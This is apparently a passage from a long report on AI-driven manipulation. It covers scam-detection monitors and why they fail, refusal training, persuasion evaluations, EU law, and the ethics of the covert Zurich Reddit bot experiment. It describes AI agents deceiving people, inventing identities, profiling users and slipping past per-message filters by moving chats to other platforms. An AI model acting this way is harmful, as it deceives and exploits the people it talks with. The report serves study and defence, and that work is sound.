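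The detection software had an easier task than it would have against a skilled manipulator. The chatbot used its techniques at set points and in distinct forms, such as claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread, and human readers recognised 88% of them. Software that detects these techniques may still miss an agent that persuades by choosing which true facts to mention.

### Filters and monitors

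A filter that checks one message at a time can catch manipulation only if some message looks bad by itself. The early weeks of romance-baiting contain no such message, so the filters in Gressel's test failed. They would also have failed against a fixed script.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can look for a sequence, such as a stranger who becomes affectionate, mentions an investment and then asks for money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a monitor that combines both kinds of check. The monitor caught every scam in a collection of romance frauds and classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly. The romance fraud result doesn't measure false alarms, because that collection contained only scams.

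False alarms matter a great deal in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, and a monitor catches every scam but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would raise about 20 false alarms for each scam it caught, and people would probably start to ignore its warnings.

It is also difficult to detect a scam early enough. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 177,989 public reports into 11,573 structured scam conversations and tested whether language models could tell when a conversation was nearing its final stage and predict what the scammer would do next. The models picked up some warning signs but struggled to follow how the risk grew from turn to turn. A monitor that recognises a scam only when the scammer asks for money may act too late to protect someone who has trusted the scammer for weeks.

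An adaptive agent can change its words and the order of its appeals, but a fraudster eventually has to ask for something, so the request is the most dependable thing to watch for. Even that can be missed when a scam moves between platforms. The chatbot of the fake dating agency in Indonesia passed each man on to Telegram before anyone asked him to pay, so a monitor run by one company would have seen only part of the conversation. Software on the user's own device could follow the whole conversation, but it would have to read people's private messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a downloadable model for their dog partly so that future versions could do this without sending the messages to another company.

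### Training models to refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse manipulative work. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found a gap in this training. Models that refused to help with a violent crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone on the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The results show that training can nearly eliminate the behaviour, but that it can return with a new release.

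Adapting its tactics gives an agent no advantage against refusal, because the model declines the task whatever tactics it would have used. But the model has to recognise the goal as harmful, and the instructions for the network of dating apps, for example, looked harmless. An operator with a downloadable model can also train it further, which may weaken its refusals by accident. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that a small model trained only on truthful, harmless persuasion became more likely to argue for harmful claims as well.

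Companies that want a persuasive model for sales or health advice therefore need safeguards in the training itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) compared several and found that the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples, and penalties for misleading ones. This kind of training helps only if the company wants its model to persuade honestly.

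### Developers' tests before release

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google's April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), places a model at the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions. The changes must also be likely to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

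If a model reaches the level, Google must write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve the safety case before outside release. Google may consider whether competitors already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for judging the risk added by one release, but if every company did this, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

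The level allows for adaptation because it concerns what a model achieves over whole interactions, but this is hard to measure. King wrote in March 2026 that Google's tests are based on the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, and that success in one subject did not predict success in another. A model that passes the tests on investment and health could therefore still be dangerous in romance fraud.

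The tests can also be too small for a finding of no significant increase to offer much reassurance. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model used manipulative tactics more often than earlier ones, but that there was no evidence it manipulated people more effectively. They point out that the odds of one kind of belief change had more than doubled compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to settle whether the new model was more effective.

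Testing the newest models also misses what operators build on older ones. In the political experiments of 2025, for example, adding a reward model made a small downloadable model as persuasive as GPT-4o, and no developer's pre-release test would have covered that combination.

### What European law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,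 whichever is higher.

The ban covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to distort it. This makes the ban suitable for learned policies, such as the chatbot in Williams's simulations that learned, without being told, which users rewarded harmful encouragement. The ban also doesn't depend on particular words or tactics, so an agent can't escape it by changing them.

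The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. A shopping assistant that manipulates five million people into spending an extra £3 each costs them £15 million in total, as much as a scam that takes £15,000 from each of 1,000 people. The scam plainly does significant harm to each victim, but no shopper loses enough to notice. Political persuasion is even harder to fit under this requirement, because swaying a few voters in every hundred could decide an election without leaving any of them measurably worse off.

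The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, help a little. They are not binding, but they list the scale of the harm and its cumulative effects among the factors to weigh, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time. A regulator could therefore argue that many small losses are significant when taken together.

An investigator would still have to show that the manipulation caused the purchases. In the e-book experiment, 61 people in 100 chose a sponsored book after persuasion, compared with 27 when the chatbot only listed such books first. Persuasion changed about 34 choices in every 100, but nobody can say which ones, because some of the 61 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. The effect can only be measured with a comparison group, which companies rarely have to provide. An adaptive agent makes the evidence harder to gather because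 each customer hears something different, so an investigator can't use one misleading advertisement as proof.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations, particularly through conversations of many turns, so it does not require an identifiable victim. However, the chapter does not cover a small company that builds a manipulative product on a less capable model.

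Rules about conduct don't require anyone to measure harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain the logic behind it. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but a similar duty to disclose a chatbot's persuasive aim would apply to the shopping assistant from its first message, whether each customer lost £3 or nothing.

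## How manipulation by AI is studied without harming people

People act differently when they know that someone is trying to manipulate them, so a realistic experiment needs participants who don't know. But research ethics requires that participants understand what they are agreeing to and don't end up worse off. Most researchers have therefore made their experiments somewhat less realistic. One team instead ran its experiment on users of a public Reddit forum without their consent, and the experiment ended in a scandal.

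### The rules on consent and deception

Many research rules go back to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, a few years after newspapers exposed a study that had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and giving extra protection to those less able to decide. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefits high. Justice means that researchers should not pick people to bear the risks merely because they are easy to reach or pressure, and that those who bear the risks should share in the benefits.

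These principles do not rule out deception. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if the study needs it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's code also requires that no honest method would work, and it forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause severe distress.

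*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions under which US regulations let an ethics board waive consent altogether. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

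Minimal risk means roughly the risk people meet in daily life. This standard suits research on AI manipulation poorly, because people meet scams and fake accounts online every day. A researcher could describe almost any online deception as minimal risk on that basis, and the standard would loosen as the internet became more deceptive.

*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) notes that psychologists allow researchers to deceive participants if the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth, while economists generally forbid deception. Economists worry that people who expect lies will stop believing what experimenters tell them about their pay. In surveys, economists and participants found an outright lie less acceptable than leaving out information.

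Sen and colleagues suggest borrowing from medical challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. To run such a trial ethically, researchers must show that no other method would answer the question, use the lowest dose that works, and take measures to keep the infection from spreading to outsiders. A manipulation experiment also has a dose, such as the length of a relationship or the size of a request, and can affect outsiders if it takes place in public.

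### How three experiments protected their participants

Researchers obtained consent and ethical approval for all the main experiments on hidden aims and on romance fraud, but they hid different things from participants.

| | Sabour and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants believed | They were trying out personalised AI advice | In the investment and health studies, they were testing a new AI platform | They were getting to know two people online |
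| What the researchers hid | The agent's aim | The model's aim, and that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist | That one partner was an AI, and that both followed a plan based on scams |
| What participants could lose | Nothing | Part of a small bonus, as far as they knew | The time it took to install a harmless app |
| What they learned afterwards | The study's purpose and the best option in each scenario | The deception, from a video and a text followed by a compulsory quiz | That one partner was an AI |

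In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, each participant played someone with a problem written in advance, which kept them from revealing anything about their own lives. But participants had no reason to be careful, because the outcome didn't affect them. They may have followed bad advice more readily as a result, or cared too little for pressure to work on them, so the results could be biased in either direction.

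Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and they treat small, apparent losses as a sign of larger ones. The petitions, donations and investments were all staged. The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window, so that they would not discover that the charities were invented. A quick search is one of the best everyday defences against a misleading salesperson, so this rule may have made the model look more effective than it would be outside the laboratory.

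Their public policies were real, however. An Indian participant who changed their mind about farm subsidies left with an opinion that came partly from a one-sided model, and the only remedy was the debriefing.

Debriefing does not always undo a false impression. In an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975), students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received made-up scores. After learning that the scores meant nothing, students who had received higher scores still rated their own ability higher. The effect largely disappeared only when the researchers also explained why such impressions persist. The compulsory quiz shows that participants understood the deception, which most studies don't check, but it doesn't show that their opinions returned to what they were before.

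Thorough debriefing also complicates later research. Akbulut and colleagues recruited people through the same kind of online platforms that other teams use, and each participant who learns that a charity was fake has reason to doubt the next one they see in a study.

Gressel and colleagues' study was the hardest to justify ethically, because they wanted people to become attached to a partner that was not what it seemed. Their ethics board accepted the deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, telling people in advance would have defeated the purpose, no honest method was feasible, and participants would get an immediate explanation and could delete their data.

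The team also limited participants' exposure by keeping the chats platonic and text-only and ending them after a week. Before the study, the researchers screened volunteers for severe distress. During it, software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. If a moderate warning sign had appeared, the team would have paused both chats, called the participant that day and offered to let them withdraw. After a severe one, the team would have ended the participant's involvement and referred them for counselling, but neither situation arose.

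These limits removed romance, months of contact and a request for money, which are much of what makes the real crime dangerous. The monitoring also helps explain why the study was so small, since a research assistant can follow 32 people closely but not the thousands needed to detect a modest effect.

The claim that the risks matched those of everyday messaging is also questionable, since few everyday contacts follow a plan taken from scammers' playbooks. One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive". Debriefing is meant to repair the harm of deception, but in a study of relationships it also ends the relationship. Another participant said after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

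### The covert experiment on Reddit

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a University of Zurich team secretly ran 34 AI accounts on the forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum, which has 3.8 million members, bans bots and requires people to disclose AI-written comments. Its users give a "delta" to a reply that changed their view.

For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in a tournament, and the system published the winner after a random delay. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a separate model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could be tailored to them. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past replies that had earned deltas.

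404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for the profiling model falsely described the users as volunteers who had given informed consent and donated their data.

Many replies used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The moderators later released 1,532 comments with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of them claimed an identity in the first person. Their headline figure of 67% also includes comments that refer to other people's identities. Some of these only mention teenagers or American tourists, so 43% is the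 better measure of impersonation.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. A delta shows that a poster publicly credited a reply with changing their view, but not that the change lasted or even that the poster was a person.

The released comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never commented twice in the same one. The experiment therefore tested comments tailored to facts a model had inferred beforehand. Even if the team had published everything, the experiment could have shown very little about agents that change tactics during a conversation.

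#### The ethics review

According to the university, one of its researchers presented the project to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. It was one of four planned studies and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The recommendations were not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow the last one.

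Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that, according to the university, the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving in September 2024. The university concluded that the researchers were responsible, but they told Reddit users that a university ethics committee had approved their work. If both accounts are accurate, the committee's opinion gave the project legitimacy after the university had stopped supervising it.

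#### The reaction

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the two groups held discussions for more than a month before the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a faculty ethics commission said that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that it had no power to block publication. The university also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important.

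Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner voiced concern about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case.

The researchers first defended the project and later apologized. They took their draft paper offline and decided not to publish the results. The university said that the researchers had made this decision themselves, and that its ethics committee would in future review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

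#### The arguments

Researchers who secretly posted AI-generated comments on Reddit said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They chose a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views, and checked every comment for harm before posting it. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they believed the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, partly because the findings could help platforms defend themselves against malicious users.

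This defence has some merit. Malicious operators don't ask for consent, and paid survey participants may not react as people do on a forum they care about. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit refined its automated detection tools as a result of the experiment, which is the kind of improvement the researchers had promised.

Critics answered that the deception itself was the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Checking each comment for harmful content could not have caught this, because a moving story about abuse does no obvious damage until readers learn that a machine invented it.

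Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had also damaged the forum, which works only if members trust that they are talking with people. The experiment exposed people outside the study, because anyone who read those discussions could have believed the invented stories. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, added that the study's scientific quality was doubtful and that "bad science is bad ethics".

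The four conditions that US regulations set for waiving consent do not bind Swiss researchers, but they are a useful check. The researchers and the university considered the risk minimal, but the critics disagree. Breaking the forum's rules and profiling its members affected people's rights. After the experiment, the team informed the moderators, who then informed everyone else.

The claim that the research was otherwise impracticable is the weakest of the four. A study isn't impracticable merely because participants might refuse. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and the forum had taken part in earlier studies.

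The arguments for and against publishing the results are more evenly balanced. If the results stay hidden, thousands of people were put through an experiment that benefits nobody. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes the moderators' reply that publication would encourage others to do the same and that researchers should have "a disincentive to violating communities in this way". This argument is convincing where an honest design was available, because other teams would otherwise learn that they could publish such a study and only have to apologize.

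Releasing the comments was a partial compromise, since others can study what the original team's accounts wrote even though the team got no publication. But the archive does not show which model or condition produced each comment, so researchers can't use it to answer the question the experiment was meant to test.

### Other ways to get realistic evidence

Researchers can avoid deceiving outsiders by building a copy of a platform. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants believed they were using an AI assistant on a live Reddit page, but the post summary, comments and usernames were all AI-generated, and nothing they typed left the study. They consented beforehand and learned the truth afterwards. However, participants had no reputation to protect and no history with the people in the discussion, which may matter a great deal in a forum that depends on trust.

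Studying existing conversations exposes no one to new manipulation. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. The subreddit's moderators contrasted this with the Zurich experiment, which experimented on people without their consent. But an archive can't show how the original poster would have reacted to a new reply. Models that play the poster are a poor substitute, since they predict real changes of mind only slightly better than chance.

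Studying old posts can also upset the people who wrote them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted after complaints from the online community whose posts they had used, even though they had ethical approval. According to the same article, a 2021 review found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned ethics review.

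Researchers can also ask people in advance to accept some deception without saying what it will be. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* told participants that they would talk with an AI and that the researchers would not describe every detail up front. After the conversation, the researchers revealed the hidden aim and asked participants how morally wrong they found it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), the researchers hid the chatbot's conversational strategies, revealed them in stages during an interview, and then let participants withdraw their data.

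The more honest a consent form is, the more it resembles a warning. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a consent statement with the caveat that some information might not be accurate, and required everyone who had talked with a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning about persuasive AI roughly halved the AI's effect on people's views. An experiment with a candid form may therefore underestimate how much the same agent would influence someone who does not expect manipulation. Researchers could measure the difference by giving half of the participants a vaguer form, as long as the ethics board accepts both.

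Protecting participants can also limit how researchers order the conditions of an experiment. In the headset experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, the ethics protocol allowed hidden use of body measurements only in the first two of four conversations, all on everyday topics. The hidden conversations always had to come first because people can't forget about the sensing once they have been told. Randomly assigning different people to hidden and disclosed sensing would avoid this fixed order but require many more participants.

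A standing panel might make participants less suspicious. People would agree to receive deceptive messages at some point during the next year, much as employees know that their company may send them a fake phishing email. Most would stop thinking about it after a few weeks. Volunteers would probably be more confident than average about spotting manipulation, so the results would still not represent everyone.

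Consent is harder to obtain from a whole forum, since moderators can say what its rules allow but can't consent for every member. A reader of the Retraction Watch article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, proposed asking members in general terms whether they would accept some deception for research that might help them, and expected them to say no. If they did, that would be a reason to hold the study elsewhere.

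Sometimes a covert field experiment carries so little risk that the objections to it are much weaker. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave awards to Reddit users, some of them while posing as a human fan. The researchers did not obtain consent, and they considered private debriefing messages unviable because users would probably not remember the award. Users' likely forgetting is a good reason to think the harm was small, but it does little to justify telling nobody. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* had already suggested that researchers could easily disclose the deception on the bot's own profile once the experiment is over.

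### Vulnerable people, scam workers and researchers

Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported an illness, which protects those most likely to suffer from manipulation. The Belmont principle of justice counts against exposing lonely or ill people to manipulation because they are convenient to recruit. It also counts against leaving them out of every study, because then nobody would know whether warnings and other protections work for them.

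One option is to test protections against manipulation, because participants could benefit. If a warning works for healthy adults, researchers could test it with people at greater risk, involving a clinician and using milder manipulation than in the original test. Researchers can also measure loneliness or low self-esteem in a healthy sample and check whether the effects of manipulation increase with either. They can avoid human participants entirely by auditing a product with a simulated user, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye.

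The trafficking survivors Gressel and colleagues interviewed faced other dangers, including reprisals from criminals and the distress of retelling what had happened. The team accepted only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. Interviews often took place on charities' secure premises or over secure connections. The researchers made no audio or video recordings, changed or removed identifying details, and kept their notes on encrypted or offline devices.

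These precautions make the findings harder to check, because the evidence consists of the interviewers' notes and nobody else can listen to the interviews. They also exclude people still trapped in the compounds, who may know best how the work has changed. Gressel and colleagues treat survivors as victims of trafficking and recommend legal immunity for those forced to commit fraud.

Listening to accounts of violence for three years can also harm the listener. The team held regular check-ins, offered university counselling and let anyone step back without penalty. The staff who played the human partners in the week-long trial had a supervised channel for reporting discomfort, since their job was to befriend strangers under false pretences.

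The Zurich researchers faced a different risk. They kept their names secret because they feared reprisals, and the university and the moderators respected this. Anonymity protected the researchers from harassment, but it also prevented the people they had deceived from finding out who was responsible.

### What to publish

Research on manipulation is dual-use, meaning the same result can help people defend against manipulation or practise it. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's source code, the full set of instructions, the interview transcripts and the scam playbook. Researchers whose identity the team has verified can request the code, subject to ethical review. The team released its artificial scam conversations, the program that generated them, and the code for testing filters on them.

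This division seems sensible, because a criminal could use a working agent immediately, while most defenders need only examples of what it produces. Some risk remains, since the paper explains the agent's design in some detail and prints part of its instructions. A set of realistic scam conversations could also help someone train a model to run scams, although the gangs already have many more real ones.

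Gressel and colleagues justify publishing by pointing out that criminals were already using language models and hiring AI specialists. Not publishing would mainly have hidden the problem from the public and from companies that could act on it.

In August 2025 the researchers reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and recommended ways to reduce the danger. Security researchers routinely warn a software company about a flaw before publishing it, so that the company can fix it. Manipulation fits this practice only partly. A company could train its model to disclose that it is an AI, but there is no quick way to make a filter recognise fraud in weeks of friendly conversation, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

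Sabour and colleagues, by contrast, published the instructions for their manipulative agents. They argue that other scientists need the instructions to check and extend the work, and that publishing them adds little danger because an agent with only a hidden aim did as much harm as one with a list of tactics.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the experiment was too small to show that the tactics made no difference. The instructions for the agent with only a hidden aim also included a scoring system that rewarded harmful choices, so someone who copied them would get a tested design. Still, a capable operator could probably write something similar, so the harm from releasing them is likely modest. The team could have got most of the scientific benefit by giving the instructions only to researchers who asked.

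Akbulut and colleagues published their test procedures and materials, and said they aimed to release their data so that others could evaluate different models. The published descriptions of invented supplements are of little use to a fraudster. Outside replication is especially valuable because Google DeepMind tested its own company's model, with oversight from its own ethics committee, which is chaired by independent academics.

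Publishing data can also harm the people it describes. Jaidka and Ahmed put the comments from the Zurich experiment in a public dataset, and treated their research as exempt from ethics review because it covers machine-written posts and contains no personally identifiable information. But some of the comments quote the person they were answering, and some were written to match a profile that a model had inferred from that person's posting history. A reader might be able to find the original discussion and guess at the profile. Removing the quotations and links would reduce this risk while keeping most of what researchers need.

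It is harder to decide whether to publish findings about which tactics work. A fraud gang with thousands of targets can learn more from its own payment records than from a paper about 200 volunteers. Defenders have no such records, so published findings probably help them more than they help the gangs. Political campaigns get much less feedback, so a large experiment that ranks persuasive methods gives them information they could not easily get themselves. The case for withholding operational details is therefore stronger in political persuasion than in fraud, even though fraud research looks more alarming.
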